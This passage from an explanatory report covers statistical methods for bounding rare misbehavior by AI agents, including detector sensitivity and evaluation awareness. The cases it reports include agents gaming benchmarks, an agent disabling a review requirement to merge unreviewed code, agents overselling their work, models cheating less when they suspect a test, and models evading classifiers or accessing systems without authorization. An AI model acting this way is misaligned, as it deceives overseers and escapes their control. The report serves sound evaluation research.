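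Accuracy was better, with an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude, in a smaller experiment that sampled real answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. This experiment included only substances for which each of 100 queries produced the keyword less than half the time. In another experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power, and the average error was 0.06 orders of magnitude. The probabilities in that experiment were often large, so there was less room for an error of several orders of magnitude.

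Extrapolation doesn't work if no run of any task has an incident, because every estimated p is zero and there are no finite scores to fit. A few incidents can also mislead. Suppose an agent runs each of 1,000 tasks ten times, with a 0.1% chance of gaming the task on each run. About ten tasks will have one incident, so their observed rates will be 10%, 100 times the true rate. A forecast based on those ten tasks would treat luck as evidence that some tasks are much riskier than others. Jones and colleagues took 100 or 500 answers per query to reduce this problem, but doing the same with long agent runs would be very expensive.

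The forecasts also assume that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, and they covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of queries. The worst-query forecast predicts only how often an agent would game the most vulnerable of many tasks, which helps a developer who worries about repeated attempts at that task. To predict the chance of any incident in a large deployment, the researchers combine the forecast tail with the probabilities of all the other queries.

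### Splitting a rare event into stages

If an incident requires several steps, its probability is the product of the probability of each step given that the earlier ones have happened. When each of four steps has a 10% chance, the whole sequence has a 0.1⁴, or 0.01%, chance. An evaluator with 400 complete runs would have a 96% chance of seeing no incidents. If the evaluator instead does 100 runs from the start of each step, each step will succeed about ten times, and the product of the four observed rates estimates the 0.01% with a relative standard error of about 60%.

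Multilevel splitting is a general version of this idea, in which the evaluator saves the cases that get closest to the event and starts new ones from them. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used it to estimate how often models produce extremely long or repetitive answers. They generate random prompts, score the answers for severity, and keep a fixed share p₀ with the highest scores. Small random changes to the prompts behind those answers produce a new set, in which the algorithm accepts only prompts that stay above the cut-off. This continues until the target severity is within reach. If it takes m − 1 rounds of selection and k of the last N answers reach the target, the estimate is

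p₀^(m − 1) × k/N.

With p₀ = 10%, two rounds and 30 successes in the last 100 answers, the estimate is 0.1² × 0.3 = 0.3%. The method needs only the model's answers, so Eshra and colleagues could apply it to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as well as ten open models, with as few as 200 answers per estimate. Their prompts came from an artificial distribution over tokens, and they say the results do not estimate how common the behavior is in actual use.

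Splitting requires a score that rises as an incident gets closer. Answer length is an obvious score for overlong answers, but there is often no equivalent for gaming. A judge's suspicion score might work if agents usually probe the scoring program before exploiting it. It would miss an agent that goes straight to the answer file in its second command, as o3 did in Thaman's benchmark. *SCARCE* (2026) tries to learn intermediate events from data to estimate how often users will get around a model's safeguards. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies splitting to a model's internal activations and reports fewer estimates of exactly zero.

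### Milestones and lost progress

Evaluators of dangerous capabilities already split long tasks, such as an agent setting up its own infrastructure, into milestones by hand and start the agent from a prepared state at each one. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculate what such a test implies if the agent fails every time. Their example is a published evaluation in which Gemini 1.0 agents failed all ten runs at each of four milestones.

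The calculation looks for the most capable agent that could plausibly have produced this record. At 97.5% confidence, an agent is plausible if it had at least a 2.5% chance of failing all 40 runs. Its chance of passing all four milestones in a row is highest if every milestone has the same success rate p, so

(1 − p)^40 = 0.025,

which gives p = 8.8%. The chance of four successes in a row is then at most 0.088⁴, or about 0.006%. Forty failures at the complete task would give an upper bound of 8.8%, so most of the reduction comes from multiplying the milestones together.

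A deployed agent may try many times, and its chance of eventually finishing depends on what it loses when it fails. Suppose the goal is to keep that chance below 1%. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row. In B attempts, each at a single milestone, there are B − 3 places where such a sequence could end, so the chance of finishing is at most (B − 3) × 0.006%. This stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. (A computer-assisted calculation extends the limit to 185.)

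If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, it needs only four successes in total, which need not be consecutive. Its chance of finishing is then at most 0.8% after 10 attempts and 1.2% after 11. **The same 40 failures therefore support 169 attempts if a failure erases all progress, but only 10 if the agent keeps its progress.** The most capable plausible agent would almost certainly finish within 169 attempts if it kept its progress.

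Both numbers depend on what Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the transport assumption, which is that the success rate from a prepared state is at least as high as the rate from any state the agent reaches by itself, whatever happened earlier in the attempt. The test does not check this assumption, which could fail if an agent that has just completed three milestones has learned something useful that the prepared state leaves out. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite earlier work by Højmark and colleagues, who found that estimates from milestones can be lower than the success rate on the complete task.

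The assumption also fails if successes have a common cause. Suppose an agent finds a powerful approach in 1% of its attempts at a task, succeeds at every step when it does, and fails at every step otherwise. Separate tests of two milestones would each show a 1% success rate, and multiplying those rates gives 0.01%, but the agent completes both milestones 1% of the time. Gaming could easily follow this pattern, because an agent that has decided to take a shortcut will probably carry out every step of the shortcut.

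The calculation also assumes that the agent cannot reach the goal without passing every milestone. This matters because an evaluator can lower the bound just by dividing the task into more milestones. With eight milestones and five failures at each, there are still 40 failures and p is still 8.8%, but the bound on completing the task without a failure falls from 0.006% to 0.088⁸, less than one in 200 million. This reduction involves no additional runs and comes entirely from assuming that the agent must pass eight separate obstacles, each difficult even for an agent that has passed the others.

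### Which methods suit long agent runs

The milestone record is the only result here that comes from agents doing long tasks, and Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues didn't compare their bound with complete attempts. The other methods have much shorter tests behind them:

| Method | What it requires | What researchers tested |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | Exact token probabilities and a proposal that covers every route | Single answers without reasoning (Angell and colleagues); outputs of up to 50 tokens (Yang and colleagues) |
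| Search for a lower bound | Exact token probabilities | Single answers of up to 128 tokens (Nazeri and colleagues) |
| Tail extrapolation | Nonzero rates for the riskiest queries | Single answers and multiple-choice questions (Jones and colleagues) |
| Multilevel splitting | A score for how close a case is to an incident | Single answers (Eshra and colleagues) |
| Milestones | Necessary steps and realistic prepared states | Ten agent runs per milestone (Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues) |

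Importance sampling looks poorly suited to full agent runs. A transcript's weight is the product of one ratio per token the model writes. If each ratio is randomly about 10% above or below 1, the weights typically vary by a factor of 2 for 50-token answers, but by more than 20,000 for 10,000-token transcripts. A few runs would then dominate the estimate. Many developers also don't give outside evaluators the token probabilities needed to calculate these ratios.

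The computer's replies cancel out of the weight because they have the same probability under both models when the commands are the same. Angell and colleagues give a formula like this for conversations with several turns, but they haven't tested it. An evaluator could also use the proposal only for one important decision, such as the command after the agent discovers an answer file, and use the original model everywhere else. Only the tokens in that command would then affect the weight. This might be practical for one known shortcut, though it would add no information about other shortcuts.

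Splitting seems the most promising approach for long runs because it doesn't require the probability of a transcript. The evaluator only needs to save the agent's memory and files and restart from them. States saved from the agent's own runs are better than states prepared by hand, since the agent has reached them.

Suppose an agent completes 1,000 ordinary runs without gaming and discovers the answer file in 20 of them. The evaluator restarts each of those 20 states 50 times, and the agent never copies the file. If the 1,000 continuations were independent, multiplying the 97.5% upper bounds for the two stages would give a 95% upper bound of about 0.01% on the rate of this kind of gaming. But the continuations come from only 20 states, so they may cluster like repeated runs of one task. Counting one observation per state raises the combined bound to about 0.5%, which is higher than the 0.3%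 from the original 1,000 runs alone. To improve on that 0.3% without assuming how similar the continuations are, the evaluator needs many different saved states as well as many restarts.

An evaluator who uses any of these methods should first test it on a behavior common enough to count directly, in the same kind of long run. Success at moderate rates doesn't show that a method works at much lower ones. When Yang and colleagues tested the sampling method from *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), it was accurate for moderately common events but found no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000. Until similar checks exist for agents, evaluators should report any indirect estimate, with its assumptions, alongside the ordinary zero-count bound rather than in place of it.

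## Undetected incidents, different conditions and large numbers of runs

The zero-count bound assumes that every unflagged run is clean, although the detector may have missed misbehavior, and it applies only to runs like those in the test. It also gives a rate per run, while a developer with millions of users needs to know how many incidents to expect.

### Missed incidents

Sensitivity, written s, is the share of true incidents that the detector flags. If an agent games with probability p and the detector never flags a clean run, a run gets a flag with probability s × p. The zero-count formula limits that product, so after n runs without a flag

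upper bound on p = (1 − 0.05^(1/n)) / s, or roughly 3/(n × s).

With no flags in 300 runs, the upper bound is 1.0% for a perfect detector, 1.2% if s is 80%, and 2.0% if s is 50%. The bound still holds if the detector sometimes flags clean runs, because false alarms only make zero flags less likely.

Evaluators rarely know s, but they can estimate it by running the detector on known incidents. If it flags all 20 of 20, the lower limit on s is 83% at 97.5% confidence, because a detector with that sensitivity would flag all 20 only 2.5% of the time. After 300 runs with no flags, the 97.5% upper bound on the flag rate is 1.22%. Dividing 1.22% by 0.83 gives an upper bound of 1.5% on the incident rate, with at least 95% confidence. If the detector flags only 16 of the 20 known incidents, the lower limit on s falls to 56% and the bound on the incident rate rises to 2.2%.

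This calculation assumes that the known incidents resemble the unknown ones. Often they don't, because somebody had to find or plant the known ones, and incidents that are easy to find are usually easy to flag. For example, Thaman reports that among models that show their reasoning, 72% of gaming episodes came with an explicit rationale in that reasoning. A detector that flagged only episodes with such a rationale would miss the other 28%, but it would score 100% in a test that used only episodes found by their rationales. If a detector's sensitivity to some kind of gaming is zero, no number of runs can bound how often that kind occurs.

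### The Reward Hacking Benchmark's detector audit

Thaman manually reviewed a random sample of 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs to check the benchmark's automatic rules. Three of the flagged runs were false alarms, and none of the unflagged runs contained gaming.

**Even if an audit of 50 unflagged runs finds no missed incidents, up to 5.8% of unflagged runs could still contain one.** The audit therefore can't support a bound as low as the paper's 1.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. (The 1.3% is a two-sided bound, and the audit's two-sided bound is 7.1%.) The 50 runs also covered 13 models, about four runs each.

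The audit also leaves the detector's sensitivity very uncertain. The average gaming rate over all models and tasks was 6.5%. If 94% of the flags were correct and 5.8% of the unflagged runs contained an incident, the rules would have caught only 53% of incidents. The real figure is probably much higher because the rules use logs of every command and file access, but the audit doesn't establish this.

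Lowering the 5.8% bound to 1.3% would require reading 229 unflagged runs and finding no missed incidents. That is almost as many runs as the 275 observations behind each model's interval. If an evaluator relies only on this kind of audit, the bound depends on how many transcripts someone has read, so the detector saves no work. Testing the detector on known incidents takes far less work, if those incidents are representative. In the example above, 20 known incidents were enough to keep the bound at 1.5%.

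The three false alarms matter most for models that seldom game. All three were borderline cases of leakage, the category for using answers or hints stored near the task. In each, the agent had listed a directory but not used what it found there. Leakage makes up 24% of the observed gaming, so a sample of 50 flagged runs should include about 12 cases, and three false alarms would be a quarter of them. Leakage is the only category the results list as dominant for DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which all have rates below 1%. Perhaps a quarter of each of those rates is false, although with only 12 cases the true share could be anywhere from 5% to 57%. Thaman calls the published rates lower bounds because the rules may miss incidents, but false alarms inflate the rates.

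### Two methods that found different incidents

METR tried both its score check and its monitoring model on a set of RE-Bench runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New). Of the five incidents found, both methods caught two, the monitoring model alone caught two, and the score check alone caught one.

Each method gives a rough test of the other. The monitor caught two of the three incidents that the score check found, which suggests a sensitivity of 67%. The score check caught two of the monitor's four, or 50%. If the methods miss incidents independently, a formula that ecologists use to count animals from two rounds of trapping estimates the total:

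total = (found by the monitor × found by the score check) / found by both = 4 × 3 / 2 = 6.

The two methods found five different incidents, and both probably missed about one more. This estimate assumes that the methods are independent, which is doubtful because a subtle incident is likely to be hard for either to find. If they are not independent in this way, the true total is higher. The estimate of the monitor's sensitivity also rests on only two out of three incidents, which gives a one-sided 95% lower limit of 13.5%. Dividing a zero-count bound by this limit would make the bound more than seven times as large. METR describes the monitor as crude and says that its published counts may be a significant underestimate.

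Checking only the flagged cases doesn't show how many incidents were missed. In a pilot with OpenAI, METR wrote a classifier to look for gaming in o3's private reasoning, and OpenAI ran it on 2,752 of METR's past queries. OpenAI shared the 15 highest-scoring cases and 10 random cases from the rest. METR confirmed that the flagged reasoning was about gaming. But even if all 10 random cases were clean, up to 25.9% of the other 2,737 queries could have involved gaming.

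A detector's sensitivity can also fall from one model to the next. METR warns that penalizing a model in training whenever a monitor catches it gaming may teach it to game in ways the monitor can't detect. Suppose an old model games 10% of runs and the detector catches 80% of incidents, so it flags 8% of runs. The new model games 4% of runs, but more subtly, so the detector catches only 25% of incidents and flags 1% of runs. Flags have fallen by a factor of 8, but gaming has fallen by a factor of only 2.5. A developer who compares two models should therefore measure the detector's sensitivity on incidents from both.

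### False alarms and the Rogan-Gladen correction

At low rates, false alarms can outnumber true incidents. Let f be the false-alarm rate, the share of clean runs that the detector flags. The share of all runs that it flags is then

q = s × p + f × (1 − p),

and solving for the true rate gives

p = (q − f) / (s − f).

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test.

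Suppose an agent has a true gaming rate of 0.5% and completes 20,000 runs. The detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. It flags 90 of the 100 runs with incidents and 199 of the 19,900 clean runs. **Of the 289 flags, 69% are false.** Even if the detector caught every incident, it would produce about two false flags for each true one. The observed flag rate is 289/20,000, or 1.445%, almost three times the true rate. The correction recovers the true rate: (1.445 − 1) / (90 − 1) = 0.5%.

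That works because the example gives the exact values of s and f. The corrected rate is 0.83% if the evaluator believes f is 0.7%, 0.16% if the evaluator believes it is 1.3%, and negative at 1.5%. A negative estimate means that false alarms could account for all the flags, and rounding it up to zero doesn't show that the agent never games. Measuring a false-alarm rate of 1% to within 0.3 percentage points takes about 4,200 runs known to be clean. The correction also increases the random error. With 1,000 runs, the standard error of the corrected estimate is 0.42 points even when s and f are known exactly, compared with 0.22 points for a perfect detector.

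The false-alarm rate is easily confused with the share of flags that are wrong, which was 6% in Thaman's audit. With 6.5% of runs flagged, that share implies a false-alarm rate of about 0.4%. If that rate applied equally to every model, correcting for it would reduce DeepSeek-V3's published rate from 0.6% to about 0.2%. This is a much larger cut than the one quarter estimated from leakage cases, but three false alarms are too few to show which estimate is closer.

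For rare gaming, having people review every flag is usually better than applying the correction. Reviewing 289 runs out of 20,000 is manageable, and if the reviewers are accurate, f drops to zero and missed incidents are the only remaining source of error. METR does this because both of its methods produce many false alarms. But reviewers also make mistakes. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a grader that flagged runs by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. At first, peralice thought the flags were caused by bugs in the grader, because the model's account of its solutions sounded honest. On closer inspection, the numbers in that account differed from those in the code, and the flags were correct.

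### Rates that differ between populations

Even with a perfect detector, a bound applies only to runs like those in the test. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a 2026 study of 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, shows how much runs can differ. Some of the sessions came from *SWE-chat*, a dataset collected from open-source developers working in public repositories, and the rest came from Transluce's own use of coding agents.

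A judge model looked for monitor evasion, in which an agent weakens a check on its work without the user's permission. In one case, an agent switched off a project's requirement that a reviewer approve every change, merged its unreviewed change, and switched the requirement back on. Transluce classed a case as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences.

Severe monitor evasion occurred in 1.9% of 4,990 SWE-chat sessions and 0.0% of 3,671 Transluce sessions. The rounded 0.0% could mean zero cases or one. If the sessions are independent, the upper bound for the Transluce sessions is 0.08% with zero cases and 0.13% with one. An evaluator with only these sessions could correctly report a very low bound for this kind of use, but applying it to SWE-chat's developers would understate their rate by a factor of at least 14. Another 100,000 Transluce sessions wouldn't reduce that error.

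Part of the difference arises because many coding sessions have no review step, so the agent has nothing to evade. One SWE-chat user, whose sessions contained explicit review rules, accounts for 41 of the roughly 95 severe cases. Without those 41 cases, the rate would be about 1.1%. If only 300 of the Transluce sessions had included a review step, and none had a severe case, the upper bound for sessions with such a step would be 1.0% instead of 0.08%. An evaluator should therefore count the runs in which the behavior was possible as well as the total number of runs.

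Opportunity doesn't explain all of the difference between the two groups. The judge also looked for overselling, where an agent describes its work as more complete or better tested than it was. An agent can do this in any session, yet the judge found it in 34.7% of SWE-chat sessions and 5.7% of Transluce sessions, counting mild cases. The two groups may differ in the models used as well as the tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 produced most of the SWE-chat sessions, and Transluce warns against comparing models in its data because each worked on a different, non-random set of tasks.

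When a test covers only part of the expected use, the evaluator can still calculate a worst case. If the tested kinds of run make up a share w of future use, then

overall upper bound = w × (bound for the tested kinds) + (1 − w).

If the incident rate is bounded at 0.1% for 95% of future use, the overall bound is 5.1%, because the test doesn't rule out an incident in every run in the other 5%. Nobody would expect that many incidents, but the formula shows that a few runs of each neglected kind of task can lower the overall bound more than thousands of extra runs of the familiar kinds.

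### When a model suspects a test

Even if the tasks match those in real use, a model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently from one that doesn't. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In 96% of cases in one of AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

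A model that suspects it is being tested may behave no differently. But suppose that a model never games when it suspects a test, games 5% of runs when it doesn't, and suspects a test in 96% of test runs. Its gaming rate in the test is 0.2%. If it never suspects a test in ordinary use, its rate there is 5%, or 25 times as high. A larger sample would estimate the 0.2% more precisely but wouldn't reduce the difference between the two rates. If 300 test runs were all clean, only about 12 would be runs in which the model didn't suspect a test, and 12 clean runs give an upper bound of 22% on its gaming rate when it doesn't suspect one.

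An experiment by peralice measured the effect of suspicion more directly. It used a honeypot, a task with a deliberately tempting shortcut, and added one line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark that measures agent behavior. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 therefore cheated about 60% as often as Fable 5.1 without the line and less than one seventh as often with it. The work took a couple of days and used one environment for this comparison. Peralice calls the results very tentative, but they suggest that two versions of a model can react very differently to the same cue.

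A developer can also look for signs of suspicion inside the model. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic's tools linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. The score doesn't show whether awareness made the choice better or worse, and cheema criticizes the system card for saying little about the size or direction of the effect. A cautious evaluator could exclude such runs, but removing 43% of the runs makes a zero-count bound about 1.75 times as large. The remaining runs may also be unusual, since those that look least like tests could offer the fewest opportunities to misbehave.

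The better solution is to run the same tasks with and without cues that suggest a test and publish both rates. Records of real use, such as Transluce's, mostly avoid the problem, but they reintroduce differences between groups of users.

### From a rate per run to incidents in use

If an agent has a true rate p and will complete N runs, the expected number of incidents is N × p. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one incident is

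1 − (1 − p)^N, or about 1 − e^(−N × p).

| True rate | Expected incidents in 1,000 runs | Chance of at least one | Expected incidents in 1 million runs | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | over 99.9% | 10,000 | near certain |
| 0.1% | 1 | 63% | 1,000 | near certain |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 9.5% | 100 | near certain |
| 0.001% | 0.01 | 1.0% | 10 | over 99.9% |
| 0.0001% | 0.001 | 0.1% | 1 | 63% |

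A test with 300 clean runs can't rule out a rate of about 10,000 incidents per million runs. If the detector catches only half of all incidents, the test can't rule out a rate of about 20,000 per million.

A promise that no incidents will happen at all requires much more evidence. For N future runs to have a 95% chance of containing no incidents, the true rate must be below about 0.051/N. Showing this with a zero-count bound takes about 58 clean test runs for every future run, or 58 million for a million future runs. A Bayesian calculation is more lenient. With a uniform prior, the chance that the next N runs are all clean, after n clean ones, is

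(n + 1) / (n + N + 1).

A 95% chance that all future runs are clean then requires about 19 clean test runs per future run. After 300 clean runs, there is a 50% chance that the next 300 are also clean and a 0.03% chance that the next million are.

Clustering lowers the chance of seeing any incidents but doesn't change the expected number. Suppose that one customer in 10,000 has a setup in which the agent games every run, and no other customer sees any gaming. The true rate is 0.01%. A developer with 1,000 customers who each make 1,000 runs would see 100 incidents on average, as in the table. But the developer has only a 9.5% chance of having such a customer, and would see about 1,000 incidents if it did.

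### What "no instances" can mean

Anthropic monitored internal use of Claude Opus 5 and reported in the July 2026 system card that the model occasionally tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, and more rarely tried to access a service illegitimately. These attempts occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. Anthropic thinks the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a separate goal.

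At a rate of 0.01%, a million completions would contain 100 such attempts and a billion would contain 100,000. If a completion is a single response from the model, the percentage of runs with an attempt could be higher than 0.01%, because an agent can produce hundreds of completions in one run. If runs averaged 200 completions and no run had more than one attempt, 2% of runs would contain an attempt. The percentage would be lower if some runs contained several.

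The system card also states that monitoring surfaced "no instances of sandbagging, malicious actions, or oversight evasion." (Sandbagging is deliberately doing badly on a test.) The upper bound for this zero count depends on the number of monitored completions and the monitor's sensitivity. The card's summary mentions several attempts at the kinds of misbehavior that monitoring did find. If there were at least four, and they made up less than 0.01% of completions, the monitor must have covered more than 40,000 completions. The upper bound for oversight evasion would then be below 0.0075% of completions if the monitor missed nothing and the completions were independent. With a million monitored completions and a sensitivity of 50%, the bound would be 0.0006%, or up to 6,000 instances in a billion completions.

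The count also depends on how evaluators define the categories. Some might class an attempt to get around a safety classifier as oversight evasion, and would then report a count above zero for the same transcripts. The rates also describe Anthropic's internal use, which may differ from customers' use as much as Transluce's sessions differed from SWE-chat's.

A zero can also come from searching the wrong set of transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed internet access was possible, and identified three incidents. It later discovered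 that the scan had missed a set of transcripts with internet access, which contained the fourth. A statistical bound from the first scan would not have applied to transcripts outside that scan.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial filter had flagged for signs of internet access. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. Finding four out of four gives a 95% lower limit of 47% on the scan's sensitivity, so the scan could have missed about half of all such incidents. The larger denominator also lowers the rate more than 2,500-fold, from three in 141,000 to four in 481 million. Most of the transcripts probably gave the model no chance to reach a real system, so the lower rate is a poor predictor of what would happen in the next test with a misconfigured connection.
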